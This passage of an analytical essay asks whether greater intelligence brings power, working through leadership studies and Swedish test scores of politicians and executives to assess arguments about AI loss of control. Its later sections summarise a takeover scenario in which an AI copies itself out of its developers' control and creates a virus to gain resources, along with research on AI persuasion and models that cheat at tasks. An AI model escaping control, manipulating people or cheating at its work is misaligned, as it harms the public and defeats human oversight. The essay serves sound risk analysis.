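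The same limits apply to an advantage from intelligence. Few people go through decades of promotion cycles in one firm, and the correlation may not be the same at the fifth level as at the first. The column with fresh luck is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a forecast.

### How far the bell curve can be trusted

The calculation of leaders' average intelligence needs only one strong assumption, that expected intelligence keeps rising in a straight line as power rises. Money and armies certainly don't follow a bell curve in their natural units, but power doesn't have to, because any ranking of people can be rescaled to a bell curve without changing their order.

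The chances of reaching the top are much more fragile, because they depend on the exact spread of power among people of a given intelligence. Suppose the average power of people at +3σ in intelligence stayed the same but the spread was 10 percent wider, perhaps because more of them became either tycoons or recluses. Their chance of reaching the top millionth would rise almost fivefold, from 2 to about 10 in 100,000. If the spread were 10 percent narrower, their chance would fall to about an eighth of the original figure. Meldgin and colleagues found something similar in simulations, where a difference in spread between men and women could often matter more at the top than a difference in averages.

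Nobody has measured that spread for very intelligent people. Only about one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, so a random sample as large as the 2004 meta-analysis, which had 40,652 participants, would include only about 55 of them. The ratio of 53 therefore shows that the advantage can be large, but it could easily be too high or too low by a factor of five.

### Whether people can be too clever to lead

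The straight line itself may bend. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that someone much more intelligent than a group will have trouble influencing it. Members won't follow an argument that is too far above them, which he took to mean more than about 1σ, while members more intelligent than the speaker will criticise it. So a speaker at x standard deviations above the group's average can influence the people between x − 1 and x, and loses the people above x:

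influence = (share of the group between x − 1 and x) − (share above x)

If intelligence in the group follows a bell curve, Simonton's model predicts that a person's influence is highest at ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, standard deviations above the group's average. That is about 18 IQ points if intelligence varies as much in the group as in the general population. Simonton thought the best level would be lower for a leader whose job is mostly to keep people happy and higher for one who mostly solves problems.

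*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested this on middle managers from multinational companies, with complete data for 171 of them. The managers took a 12-minute intelligence test, and about eight people who worked with each of them, mostly subordinates, rated how they led. Ratings of good leadership rose steeply with IQ up to about 120 and then fell, even after the researchers controlled for personality, sex, age, company, country and year. The straight-line part of the relationship added only about half a percentage point to the variance explained, while the curved part added 3.4 points, so a study that looked only for a straight line would have mostly missed the relationship.

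If the fitted parabola held at every IQ, a manager with an IQ of 145 would get the same ratings as one with an IQ of 95, but the study had too few high-scoring managers to support that claim. Judging by the average and spread of the managers' scores, only about 40 of the 171 had an IQ above 120, where the curve starts to fall, and about 10 had one above 130.

The result also concerns how colleagues rate current managers, so it may not apply to who gets the jobs. Antonakis and colleagues stress that an intelligent manager may be effective without being rated so, and they expect the best IQ for chief executives to be much higher than 120. Simonton's theory supports this expectation, because it holds that the best IQ for a leader depends on the group. In the ladder with fresh luck, the people on the fifth rung have an average IQ of 132, so their ideal leader would have an IQ close to 150. But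 someone with that IQ would be a poor match for the people on the bottom rung and might never get past the first promotions.

If the curve applies at every level, the average leader could still be about as bright as the straight line predicts, but someone at +3σ would have no advantage, or a much smaller one than the ratio of 53 implies. The psychologist Cecil Gibb was pessimistic, writing in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

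### Traits that multiply

The model adds intelligence to everything else, so brilliance helps a person with no drive as much as a person with plenty. Judge, Colbert and Ilies suggested that the effects of traits may multiply instead, so that a leader needs intelligence together with traits such as dominance and persistence.

If the factors behind power multiply instead of adding, the model still applies to the logarithm of power, because ranking people by the product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. But a correlation with power in its raw units would be misleadingly small. Suppose we measure power by the number of people someone commands, and each σ of power multiplies this number by about seven. A correlation of .27 with the logarithm would then be only .07 with the raw number, because the few people who command the most dominate the calculation.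 This affects leadership ratings, which use short scales, much less than it would affect measures of wealth or company size.

A modest correlation can understate how intelligent the most powerful people are if intelligence helps only people who have some other trait. Suppose half the population has drive and is on average 1σ ahead of the other half in power, and that intelligence correlates .50 with power among driven people but has no effect among the others. The correlation in the whole population would be about .22, and a simple model that applied it to everyone would put the average IQ of the most powerful millionth at 117. But almost all of them would come from the driven half, and their average IQ would be about 136.

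So the correlation could be modest in ordinary groups but strong among the people who compete for great power. Apart from Kemp's study of military officers, though, there is little evidence for such combinations.

### More than one ladder

There is also no single scale of power. Party leaders, billionaires and generals hold different kinds of power, and intelligence may matter more for gaining some kinds than others. Suppose its correlation is .40 with wealth and .10 with elected office. The richest millionth would then average an IQ of 130, and the top millionth in elected office would average 107. Combined in equal numbers, the two groups would average about 119, the same as if both correlations were .25.

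Someone three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would have about a 5 in 100,000 chance of joining the richest millionth but only about a 4 in a million chance of reaching the top of politics. If intelligent people know this, or prefer the work that leads to wealth, they will tend to choose that work over politics, where intelligence counts less. A study of politicians alone would then underestimate how much power intelligence brings.

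## From small groups to companies and governments

The model of the very top positions applies a correlation measured mostly in small groups to a whole society. That step needs separate evidence, because winning a seat in parliament or the top job in a company has little in common with an hour's discussion among students.

### How the contests differ

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual way into the Swedish parliament. A citizen joins a party and hopes to get onto its ranked list of candidates for the municipal council. Councillors keep their ordinary jobs and are paid only for the meetings they attend. A few later move up to the party's list for the national parliament. Of the members of parliament (MPs) elected in 2010, 72 percent had previously won a council seat for the same party.

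Rising through a political party takes years, so colleagues have far more time to judge a person's ability than students in a laboratory group do. That should strengthen the link between intelligence and leadership. But voters learn less about a candidate than group members learn about each other, and a board that hires an outsider relies on interviews and a record it may not be able to interpret. Both should weaken the link.

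The people competing for a safe seat have all won earlier contests, so they are also more alike in intelligence than students in a leaderless group, who are a fairly random mix. Money and family connections hardly matter in a laboratory, but they can help people get into office or the family firm. If these advantages are unrelated to intelligence, they lower its correlation with power.

Candidates must also want the post. A student taking part in an experiment gives up nothing by leading, but a lawyer who enters politics may give up a lucrative career. Several economic models therefore predict that politics will attract less able people, because they give up less to enter it.

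These differences have opposite effects, and reasoning alone can't tell us which effects are larger. The 2004 meta-analysis by Judge, Colbert and Ilies is somewhat reassuring, because it found the same corrected correlation between intelligence and leadership, .27, in student samples and in organisations. But in organisations the 80 percent credibility interval included zero, which implies that the true correlations have a standard deviation of at least .21 and that brighter people had no advantage in at least one workplace in ten. The researchers also couldn't test whether the correlation changes with the leader's level, so the .27 may mostly describe supervisors and middle managers.

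### Intelligence tests of Swedish politicians

Sweden has unusually good data on higher posts because its army used to test almost every young man. Dal Bó and colleagues linked the test results of men born between 1951 and 1980 to records of everyone who ran for municipal or national office from 1982 to 2010. About 90 percent of these men went through enlistment, nearly all at 18 or 19, before any university course could affect their scores. They had reason to try hard because better results led to more rewarding military postings. They never learned their exact scores, so no party could have picked them for high scores.

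The written test covered verbal, numerical, spatial and technical problems, and the army converted the result to a scale from 1 to 9. Men who scored 5 or more also had an interview with a psychologist, who gave them a leadership score based on social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability. The table shows the averages in standard deviations above the average man.

| Group | Intelligence, elections 1991–2010 | Intelligence, 2011 | Leadership score, 2011 |
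|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates for municipal councils who were not elected | +.26σ | +.21σ | +.12σ |
| Municipal councillors | +.47σ | +.42σ | +.29σ |
| Mayors | +.68σ | +.58σ | +.65σ |
| Members of parliament | +.84σ | +.68σ | +.76σ |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | | +.84σ | +.88σ |
| Lawyers and judges | | +.89σ | +.71σ |
| Medical doctors | | +1.21σ | +.71σ |

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman cite the 2011 column in the debate about advanced AI. MPs' average score is higher in the pooled elections than in 2011, possibly because of age. The oldest men with test scores were 40 at the 1991 election, so the data for the early elections cover only MPs who entered parliament young, and those MPs may have been especially able. Chance could also explain some of the gap, since the 2011 average for MPs is based on fewer than 200 men.

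In Sweden, the average score rises with each step from candidate to MP. Able people enter politics there even though they earned well above the average before taking office, which contradicts the prediction that politics attracts the less able. Even in parties with almost no chance of winning a paid post, politicians were considerably brighter than the average citizen of their municipality. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that many must enter politics because they care about it.

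They also compared politicians with their own siblings, which helps control for family background. Councillors scored about .33σ higher on intelligence than their brothers, which is 70 percent of their .47σ advantage over the population. If family background explained the link, councillors would score about the same as their brothers. Brothers can still differ in schooling or health, so this doesn't prove that intelligence itself wins seats, but it makes family background an unlikely explanation for most of the link.

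Inherited advantage seems weak in Swedish politics generally. The fathers of councillors had almost exactly the same spread of incomes as other men of their generation, while the fathers of doctors and chief executives were much more likely to be rich.

### Checking the model against parliament

The average IQ of MPs gives a rough test of the formula that leaders' average intelligence equals r times their average power. Sweden had about 7 million adults and 349 MPs, or one in 20,000. If the MPs were the 349 most powerful people in the country, they would average 4.1σ above the mean in power. The correlation that would produce their intelligence scores is therefore:

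r = .68 / 4.1 = .17 (2011), or .84 / 4.1 = .20 (elections 1991–2010)

This calculation doesn't remove the noise in the army tests. The comparable small-group correlation, for an unselected population and with the test noise left in, is about .20 to .23, depending on the allowance for publication bias. The figure from parliament is close to that or slightly below it.

The assumption that MPs are the 349 most powerful Swedes is certainly false. Bankers, generals, newspaper editors and union leaders can all have more influence than a backbencher. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, mayors are usually considered more influential and prestigious than ordinary MPs, yet they score lower on the intelligence test. If MPs are typical of the 7,000 most powerful Swedes, they average only 3.4σ above the mean in power, and the implied correlation between intelligence and power rises to between .20 and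 .25.

The calculation is only a rough test of the model, because we would have counted any correlation from about .15 to .30 as a success. But it could have failed. MPs have an average IQ between 110 and 113, whereas they would average about 137 if power correlated .60 with intelligence, and 100 if intelligence were irrelevant. The same calculation for doctors gives a correlation of about .4 between intelligence and entering medicine, so the method doesn't produce .2 for every profession.

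Similar results can also come from different processes. Students judge one another after an hour's talk, whereas Swedish parties rank their own members. On municipal lists, ability scores are highest for first-place candidates and mostly fall from there to eighth place. The fall is steeper where elections are close, which suggests that parties pay more attention to ability when they could lose. MPs also have almost three more years of education than the average adult, so some of the effect of intelligence may come through university.

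The personality results match those from small groups less well. MPs' leadership scores imply a correlation with power of about .2, no higher than for intelligence, whereas in small groups extraversion was clearly ahead of intelligence. The army gave leadership scores only to men with at least average intelligence scores, who tend to score higher on leadership too, so politicians may be further above the whole population than the table suggests. Another possible explanation is that parties care less than student groups about how forceful someone is.

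### Chief executives

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer's *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018) uses the same army tests for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. Instead of the leadership score, it uses the psychologists' rating of each man's general fitness for military life, which the paper calls noncognitive ability. Men who were outgoing, responsible, persistent and calm scored higher, so the rating is roughly a mixture of extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability.

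The median chief executive of a large company (assets of more than 10 billion Swedish kronor, or about $1.3 billion) outscored 83 percent of men on intelligence and 92 percent on noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74 percent. The table applies the parliament calculation to these data, counting at each company-size cut-off everyone who ran a company of that size or larger.

| Assets of the company (kronor) | Chief executives | Average power if they are the top men | Intelligence | Implied r | Noncognitive ability | Implied r |
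|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any size in the study | 26,023 | 2.4σ | +.50σ | .21 | +.66σ | .27 |
| Over 100 million | 4,086 | 3.0σ | +.78σ | .26 | +.95σ | .31 |
| Over 1 billion | 820 | 3.5σ | +.91σ | .26 | +1.10σ | .32 |
| Over 10 billion | 148 | 3.9σ | +1.04σ | .27 | +1.30σ | .33 |

The results for companies match those for small groups more closely than the results for politics do, both for intelligence and for how much better personality predicts leadership than intelligence does. The implied correlation also hardly changes between companies with 100 million kronor and those with 10 billion, as expected if average intelligence rises linearly with power.

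Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait raises a man's chance of becoming a chief executive when the other traits are held constant. The average chance was 1.1 percent. An increase of one standard deviation in noncognitive ability added 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for intelligence and 0.12 for height. Personality therefore mattered about twice as much as intelligence, as extraversion did in the pooled studies of leader emergence. Adams and colleagues calculated that a centimetre of height added nearly as much as one IQ point.

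One man in 8,600 reaches the level of the large-company executives, whose IQs average about 116. The promotion model predicts this average for r = .27 if everything else about a person carries over from one promotion to the next. If luck started afresh at each promotion, the model would predict about 126 for r = .27 but 117 for r = .17, so we can't determine from these averages whether small advantages accumulate or the correlation was higher to begin with.

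The table compares the 148 executives' scores with the bell-curve model's predictions at r = .27. The model fits their average score much better than the spread of their scores.

| Army score | Approximate IQ | Share of all men | Executives observed | Executives predicted | Observed per 100,000 men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Below 94 | 35% | 1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 94 to 103 | 22% | 11 | 17 | 4 |
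| 6 | 103 to 110 | 17% | 34 | 24 | 15 |
| 7 | 110 to 117 | 13% | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| 8 | 117 to 126 | 8% | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 9 | Above 126 | 4% | 25 | 37 | 47 |

(The predicted numbers add up to 149 because of rounding.) The model predicts a standard deviation of about 14.5 IQ points among the executives, but the actual figure is about 9. Some of the variation at the top is lost because all IQs above 126 count as a 9, but that doesn't explain why only one executive scored below 5.

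Below-average intelligence therefore seems to be a much bigger obstacle than the model assumes. Education is one likely reason. About 86 percent of the large-company executives had a university degree, compared with 26 percent of men in general. A board that considers only graduates would exclude most men with low scores. This supports the idea that people treat intelligence partly as a minimum standard for leaders.

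The shortage at the other end is smaller, and men with the highest score were still the most likely to run a large company. Some of them may have preferred other careers, such as medicine, since 28 percent of doctors have the top score.

These data also help show whether people can be too clever to lead. Adams and colleagues divided the men with the top score into four groups of about 1 percent of the population each, and found that executives' pay kept rising with intelligence in a roughly straight line. Antonakis and colleagues had found that ratings of middle managers fell above an IQ of about 120. Both findings could be right, because a subordinate's rating and a salary measure different things, but the pay data make it less likely that high intelligence holds people back in business. The highest of the four groups starts at an IQ of about 135, so a decline at 150 could still go unnoticed.

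High scores were far from enough to get someone to the top. When Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, more than 60,000 men scored higher than the median large-company executive. About 18,000 of them worked in corporate management, and 3,610 ran smaller companies. Some managers don't want the top job, but that is unlikely to be true of nearly all these men. Experience, connections, luck and abilities that the army didn't measure must account for much of the remaining difference between them and the executives.

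### Founders, heirs and other countries

Most chief executives need a board to choose them, but founders and heirs don't. In the Swedish data, executives of companies without family owners averaged .59σ above the mean in intelligence, compared with .32σ for founders and .30σ for heirs. Much of the gap exists because family companies are smaller and in different industries. After Adams and colleagues adjusted for these differences, founders were still .12σ behind and heirs .15σ. Intelligence and personality were also more weakly related to company size among founders and heirs than among other executives.

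We would expect this for heirs if family ties replace part of the competition. The study doesn't show that founding a company demands little intelligence. The average founder's company had assets of only 38 million kronor, or about $5 million, so the study provides almost no evidence about people who build giant companies from scratch, who are among the most powerful people in the world.

The most comparable evidence on politicians comes from Finland. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, by Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, uses the Finnish army's tests of male conscripts to compare local and national politicians with unsuccessful candidates and the general population. On average, unsuccessful candidates scored better than the population, and elected politicians scored better still. The Stockholm School of Economics reports in its summary that Finnish politicians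 are also more motivated and honest than average.

The order of the Finnish results suggests that ability matters both for becoming a candidate and for winning the election. Able candidates may win because they are better known or run better campaigns, rather than because voters judge ability directly. Still, the Finnish results make it harder to argue that Swedish politicians are bright only because their parties choose them carefully. The honesty result contrasts with the finding that narcissists tend to emerge as leaders, though conscripts who want to make a good impression may overstate their honesty.

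For most other countries, researchers have had to use education as a substitute for intelligence. Studies find that Brazilian mayors and Italian, Argentine and American legislators are much better educated than the people they represent. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because in many countries education depends heavily on parents' money.

The same problem affects an estimate for American business. The psychologist Jonathan Wai calculated in 2013 that 38.6 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives had attended a university so selective that they were probably in the top 1 percent for ability. If they were, the correlation between intelligence and power would be about .43, far above the Swedish .27. In Sweden, 17 percent of large-company executives were in the top 4 percent for ability. But selective American universities also admit athletes and the children of donors, so attendance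 is a poor substitute for a test score.

Adams and colleagues doubt that chief executives outside Sweden would look very different. Relative to its population, Sweden has about 50 percent more companies among the world's 2,000 largest than the United States or Britain does, and they expect Swedish boards to choose chief executives at least as carefully. This argument is reasonable for other rich countries with professional managers, but weaker where the state or a few families own most large companies.

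Politics probably varies more between countries. Dal Bó and colleagues warn against extrapolating from Sweden, which has been a stable democracy for a century, funds most campaigning from taxes and has schools of fairly equal quality. Most candidates who campaigned for personal votes in its municipal elections spent less than $600. In a country where a campaign costs millions, wealth must count for more, and intelligence will count for less unless it helped the candidate get rich.

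No comparable test scores seem to exist for the rulers of autocracies. A dictator who fears a coup has a reason to promote loyal officials over able ones, which could make the correlation between ability and rank in his government weak or negative. Seizing power may require unusual skill at judging people and timing. The Swedish figures can't settle either possibility. They also cover only men, although women held about 42 percent of the seats in the Swedish parliament over these elections.

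## Does the evidence show that greater intelligence brings little power?

In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman used the Swedish test scores to argue against the "loss of control" scenario, in which powerful AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. They accepted that AI would surpass people at many technical jobs, including software engineering and hacking. But they doubted that it would be much better than people at running a company or a country, partly because current leaders don't have exceptional scores.

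They imagined two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. In the other, an AI also makes the strategic decisions. They thought an AI engineer might well beat a human engineer who lacked AI tools, but that the advantage of an AI chief executive would be "much more muted, if any".

The part of their case that relies on test scores needs four premises:

1. If skill at processing information were the key to leading companies and countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of test scores, about 3σ above average. They don't.
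2. Intelligence tests measure the kind of ability in which AI would most exceed people.
3. What holds among people also holds for a system far more able than any person.
4. A system that isn't much better than people at leading can't gain much power over them.

If all four are true, a highly intelligent AI would have no large advantage over people who use AI as a tool. Barak and Edelman state the first two outright, give a separate argument for the third, and say less about the fourth.

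### Premise 1: leaders don't have exceptional scores

Swedish members of parliament and chief executives score well below +3σ on average, so the correlation between intelligence and power is lower than the premise requires. But the premise requires a high correlation. For the most powerful one-millionth of people to average +3σ, the correlation would have to be about .6. For nine in ten of them to come from the top thousandth in intelligence, it would have to be almost .8.

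No stable trait that psychologists measure comes near this, and even the Big Five and intelligence combined reach only about .55. Extraversion and dominance also fail this test, yet both clearly help people become leaders. So the absence of +3σ leaders shows that intelligence isn't decisive, not that it's unimportant. Even at a correlation of .27, the bell-curve model gave someone at +3σ roughly fifty times an average person's chance of reaching the top millionth, though that ratio is very uncertain.

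Barak and Edelman make a better argument by comparing professions. In the Swedish data, doctors score higher than chief executives of large companies but earn only a third as much. If cleverer chief executives were worth much more to companies, boards that pay such salaries should already be hiring them. Barak and Edelman admit that boards might be making a mistake but find this implausible.

However, doctors have to pass years of academic exams, which select for the abilities that intelligence tests measure, whereas a board has to judge a candidate's intelligence from interviews and a career. The board also wants experience, calm and a willingness to lead, and few people are exceptional in all of these as well as in intelligence. At a correlation of .27, being 1σ better in everything else is worth as much as being 3.6σ more intelligent, so boards will often have good reasons to pass over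 the most brilliant candidate. A company that had one AI system with all these qualities wouldn't face this trade-off, because it could run many copies.

The comparison also assumes that leaders' jobs differ from the other jobs mainly in needing longer-term plans. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that scientists make long-term plans too. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof.

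Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts in 2022, makes a similar argument from everyday evidence. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, that elected politicians are only somewhat brighter than their voters, that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world, and that elephants don't rule gnats despite being more intelligent.

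The income figure and the example of the politicians both fit a modest correlation. Mensa is weaker evidence, since people join it for company and puzzles, and most people with high IQs don't belong to it. Elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, so there is little that the elephants' intelligence could have helped them win.

### Premise 2: tests measure what AI would be good at

Writers who worry about advanced AI, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, mean more by "intelligence" than a test score. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might develop: hacking, technology research, economic productivity, improving its own intelligence, social manipulation and strategic planning. If a talent for reading people counts as intelligence, studies based on test scores understate how much intelligence helps people lead.

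Barak and Edelman agree that there is more to intelligence than "booksmarts". But they argue that AI's main advantage over people would be its ability to process a lot of information quickly, and that test scores roughly measure this ability in people. If so, the modest correlation between test scores and leadership is the relevant one, even if intelligence includes other abilities.

This reply limits the argument to systems that are superhuman only at the kind of thing tests measure, so the argument does not cover a system that is also unusually good at persuasion or strategy. According to Häggström (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon objected that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses a different notion of intelligence in each of its two premises. The argument from leaders' scores has the same flaw if "intelligence" means test performance in the evidence and every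 mental ability in the conclusion.

Whether AI's advantages will extend to social skill is an empirical question. Barak and Edelman were sceptical in 2022, writing that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. Researchers have since tested AI's social skills on adults.

### Evidence on persuasion

*Artificial Influence* (2023) lists several reasons why AI might become more persuasive than people. It can draft many messages and choose the one most likely to work, it doesn't get tired, and each conversation costs little. At that time, AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people.

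*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI systems with skilled persuaders who had a financial incentive to try hard. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a human or an AI, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

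The human persuaders included ordinary people from an online panel, the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them former world champions), and 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points, compared with the control group) | AI's lead over them (points) |
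|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see how their earlier conversations had shifted opinion and read what the AI would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's lead to about 4 points. When they estimated each human persuader's effect separately, no one matched the AI's average effect.

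The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. Without these limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. With both limits, the AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a margin of error of less than two points, and the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

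These results partly support Barak and Edelman. They were right about what AI's advantage would be, since speed and volume of information explain most of the AI's lead. But that advantage mattered in persuasion, where they had expected it to help little. Even the slowed-down AI did as well as world-class debaters who had practised against it.

The finding also resembles research showing that people who talk more are more likely to become leaders. But nobody in a spoken discussion can talk five times as fast as everyone else, so an AI that had to take turns might lose most of its lead. The experiments used only text, and all the persuaders were strangers to their audiences. A politician or manager whose audience already trusts them may do better than the debaters did.

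Another experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Professional canvassers increased it by about 7 pence, although their firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of the effect on opinion didn't last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI still had a small lead over the human persuaders on opinions, so repeated conversations might add up, but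 nobody has tested this. Changing someone's view of a policy for a few months is also a much smaller achievement than getting them to follow you for years.

### Premise 3: the pattern among people extends to AI

The leadership studies contain almost nobody with an IQ above 145, so their correlations don't directly show what would happen far beyond that. If we extended the straight line, a correlation of .27 would give someone 10σ above average in intelligence an expected power 2.7σ above average. That would put a person who was average in every other way in the top one in 290. But the IQ scale ranks people against each other, and nobody is at 10σ. The line could also flatten out or become much steeper.

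People who expect AI to become very powerful often argue that humans are nearly identical in ability, so comparing them can't show how much a large difference would matter. Grace disagrees, citing chess. The best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, while an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random, according to guesses on a chess forum. The human range is therefore wide compared with the gap between random and amateur play. Computers also took about four decades to go from amateur level to world champion.

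I'm cautious about taking much comfort from the chess example. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2,000 points lower than their opponent can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games, so a large difference in chess ability leads to near-total dominance. Chess ratings also depend heavily on practice, so they don't show how widely people differ in intelligence.

There is a similar problem with the argument that a more intelligent AI would rule over humans just as humans, being more intelligent, rule over chimpanzees. Both essays argue that humans owe their power mostly to knowledge that they share and pass on. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Barak and Edelman say that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later, not because he was cleverer.

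This weakens the analogy with chimpanzees, but it is only limited reassurance about AI. An AI system can read much of what people have written down, and Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at using this knowledge and at coordinating. But she also points out that a system somewhat smarter than one person shouldn't be able to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with a mathematician as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it.

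Barak and Edelman's own argument for extending the pattern to AI is that intelligence has diminishing returns when people have to plan far ahead. They compare it to weather forecasting, where sophisticated models are much better than simple rules for the next few days but hardly better for next month. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they swamp the forecast. If errors double at a steady rate, then:

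extra days of useful forecast = days for errors to double × log₂(improvement in accuracy)

If forecast errors doubled every two days (an invented figure), measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by about 20 days, and measurements a million times as accurate by only about 40. If companies and countries are similarly unpredictable, even a huge advantage in intelligence would do little to improve a ten-year plan.

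This seems right about forecasting, but leaders can make a decision, see what happens and change course, so they don't have to predict ten years ahead. A system that notices changes sooner and reacts better could gain an advantage at every step. Leaders also compete, and Grace notes that success in a contest depends on being better than your opponent, so extra ability can keep helping even when neither side can see very far ahead.

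Barak himself has since written, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026), that a player with a large intelligence advantage could predict an opponent's strategy and use strategies the opponent doesn't know exist. He concludes that well-intentioned people should usually be able to defend themselves if intelligence depends on computing power and they have more of it than attackers.

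If people have AI tools, an independent AI in the contest between the two firms has to outperform people *with* those tools. Grace thinks an AI that pursues its own goals might still have advantages, because it can use its abilities without a clumsy interface and keep the final goal in mind at every step. But the interface matters less for big decisions. For example, someone who is quick at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but anyone can use a calculator when choosing a mortgage.

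### Premise 4: power requires being a good leader

People can get power without a group choosing them as its leader, for example by inventing a weapon, getting rich or using force. A low correlation between intelligence and leader emergence is weak evidence about how much intelligence helps people get power in these ways.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe such a route in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Barak summarises. An AI called Sable gains power without anyone choosing it as a leader. It copies itself out of its developers' control and creates a virus, and people desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent and eventually to build robots and nanotechnology.

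But Sable does need people to hand over resources, at least for a while. Grace argues that power usually depends on things like money, allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy, and that an AI may have none of them. It may have no right to own property or vote, and its owners would collect whatever it earned. Employers may also avoid an AI whose goals they can't check, even if it does the work well. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise separate what a system can do from how much power people let it have.

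People can remove these obstacles. A company that gives its AI a bank account and lets it sign contracts may do better than a more cautious competitor. Barak considers Sable less realistic than *AI 2027*, a scenario in which each AI system helps build the next one and the systems gradually become less trustworthy. In that scenario, the AI doesn't start from nothing, because it gains influence as laboratories and governments use it for important work.

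Grace notes that large companies can do things no individual could, pursue goals that don't match everyone else's and seek power, yet people mostly keep them under control. This is some evidence that a more capable agent doesn't automatically take over. But companies consist of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes. Barak worries that AI systems working for a government would do neither.

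More intelligent AI could also bring power to the people who own or use it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI may mostly help those who can already afford to use it widely, or the companies that build it, which can decide what positions their models argue for. It could also help small charities and activists if it is cheap enough. Barak also expects people with access to the most advanced models to gain an advantage over those without. None of this requires an AI with goals of its own, so the test scores of today's leaders are no reason to dismiss it.

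### What has changed since 2022

Barak and Edelman based part of their argument on how developers trained AI at the time. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. They expected this to continue because, if every action risks leading to a dead end, the chance of ever reaching a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1 percent risk per step, a system would complete 100 steps about 37 percent of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 0.004 percent of the time. They therefore expected powerful AI systems to learn mostly from short tasks.

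Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models, especially on mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a computer can check. Barak's 2026 essay mentions an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of the model's reasoning was 125 pages long, and Barak concludes that the model can clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans".

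This contradicts the earlier essay less than it may seem to. Barak and Edelman accepted for the sake of argument that such systems might exist, and only denied that they would have a large advantage. They also counted a task as short-term if someone could judge the result on its own merits, which is true of a mathematical proof however long it takes to find. But a company's strategy may take years to judge, which makes it a poor source of rewards for training, so progress in mathematics doesn't show that AI will make equally fast progress in running companies.

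Still, the range of tasks that AI can do has grown quickly. Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) cites the best-known measure, from the research organisation METR. It estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for a model it tested in 2026. Sixteen hours is long for a programming task, but a chief executive's plans cover far longer periods. Barak thinks the pace may be increasing as developers use AI to build better AI.

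His view of the danger has also become less absolute. In Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he claimed that humanity could survive a superintelligence with bad goals, and he expected the economic and social effects of very capable AI to take much longer than the technical progress. By July 2026 he wrote that a scenario like *AI 2027* was unlikely but that he couldn't fully rule it out. His main reason for optimism had shifted from leaders' ordinary test scores to how current models fail. They usually misunderstand a task or cheat at it instead of secretly pursuing an unrelated goal, so he thinks people can still use AI systems to monitor one another. He accepts that this could change as models become more capable.

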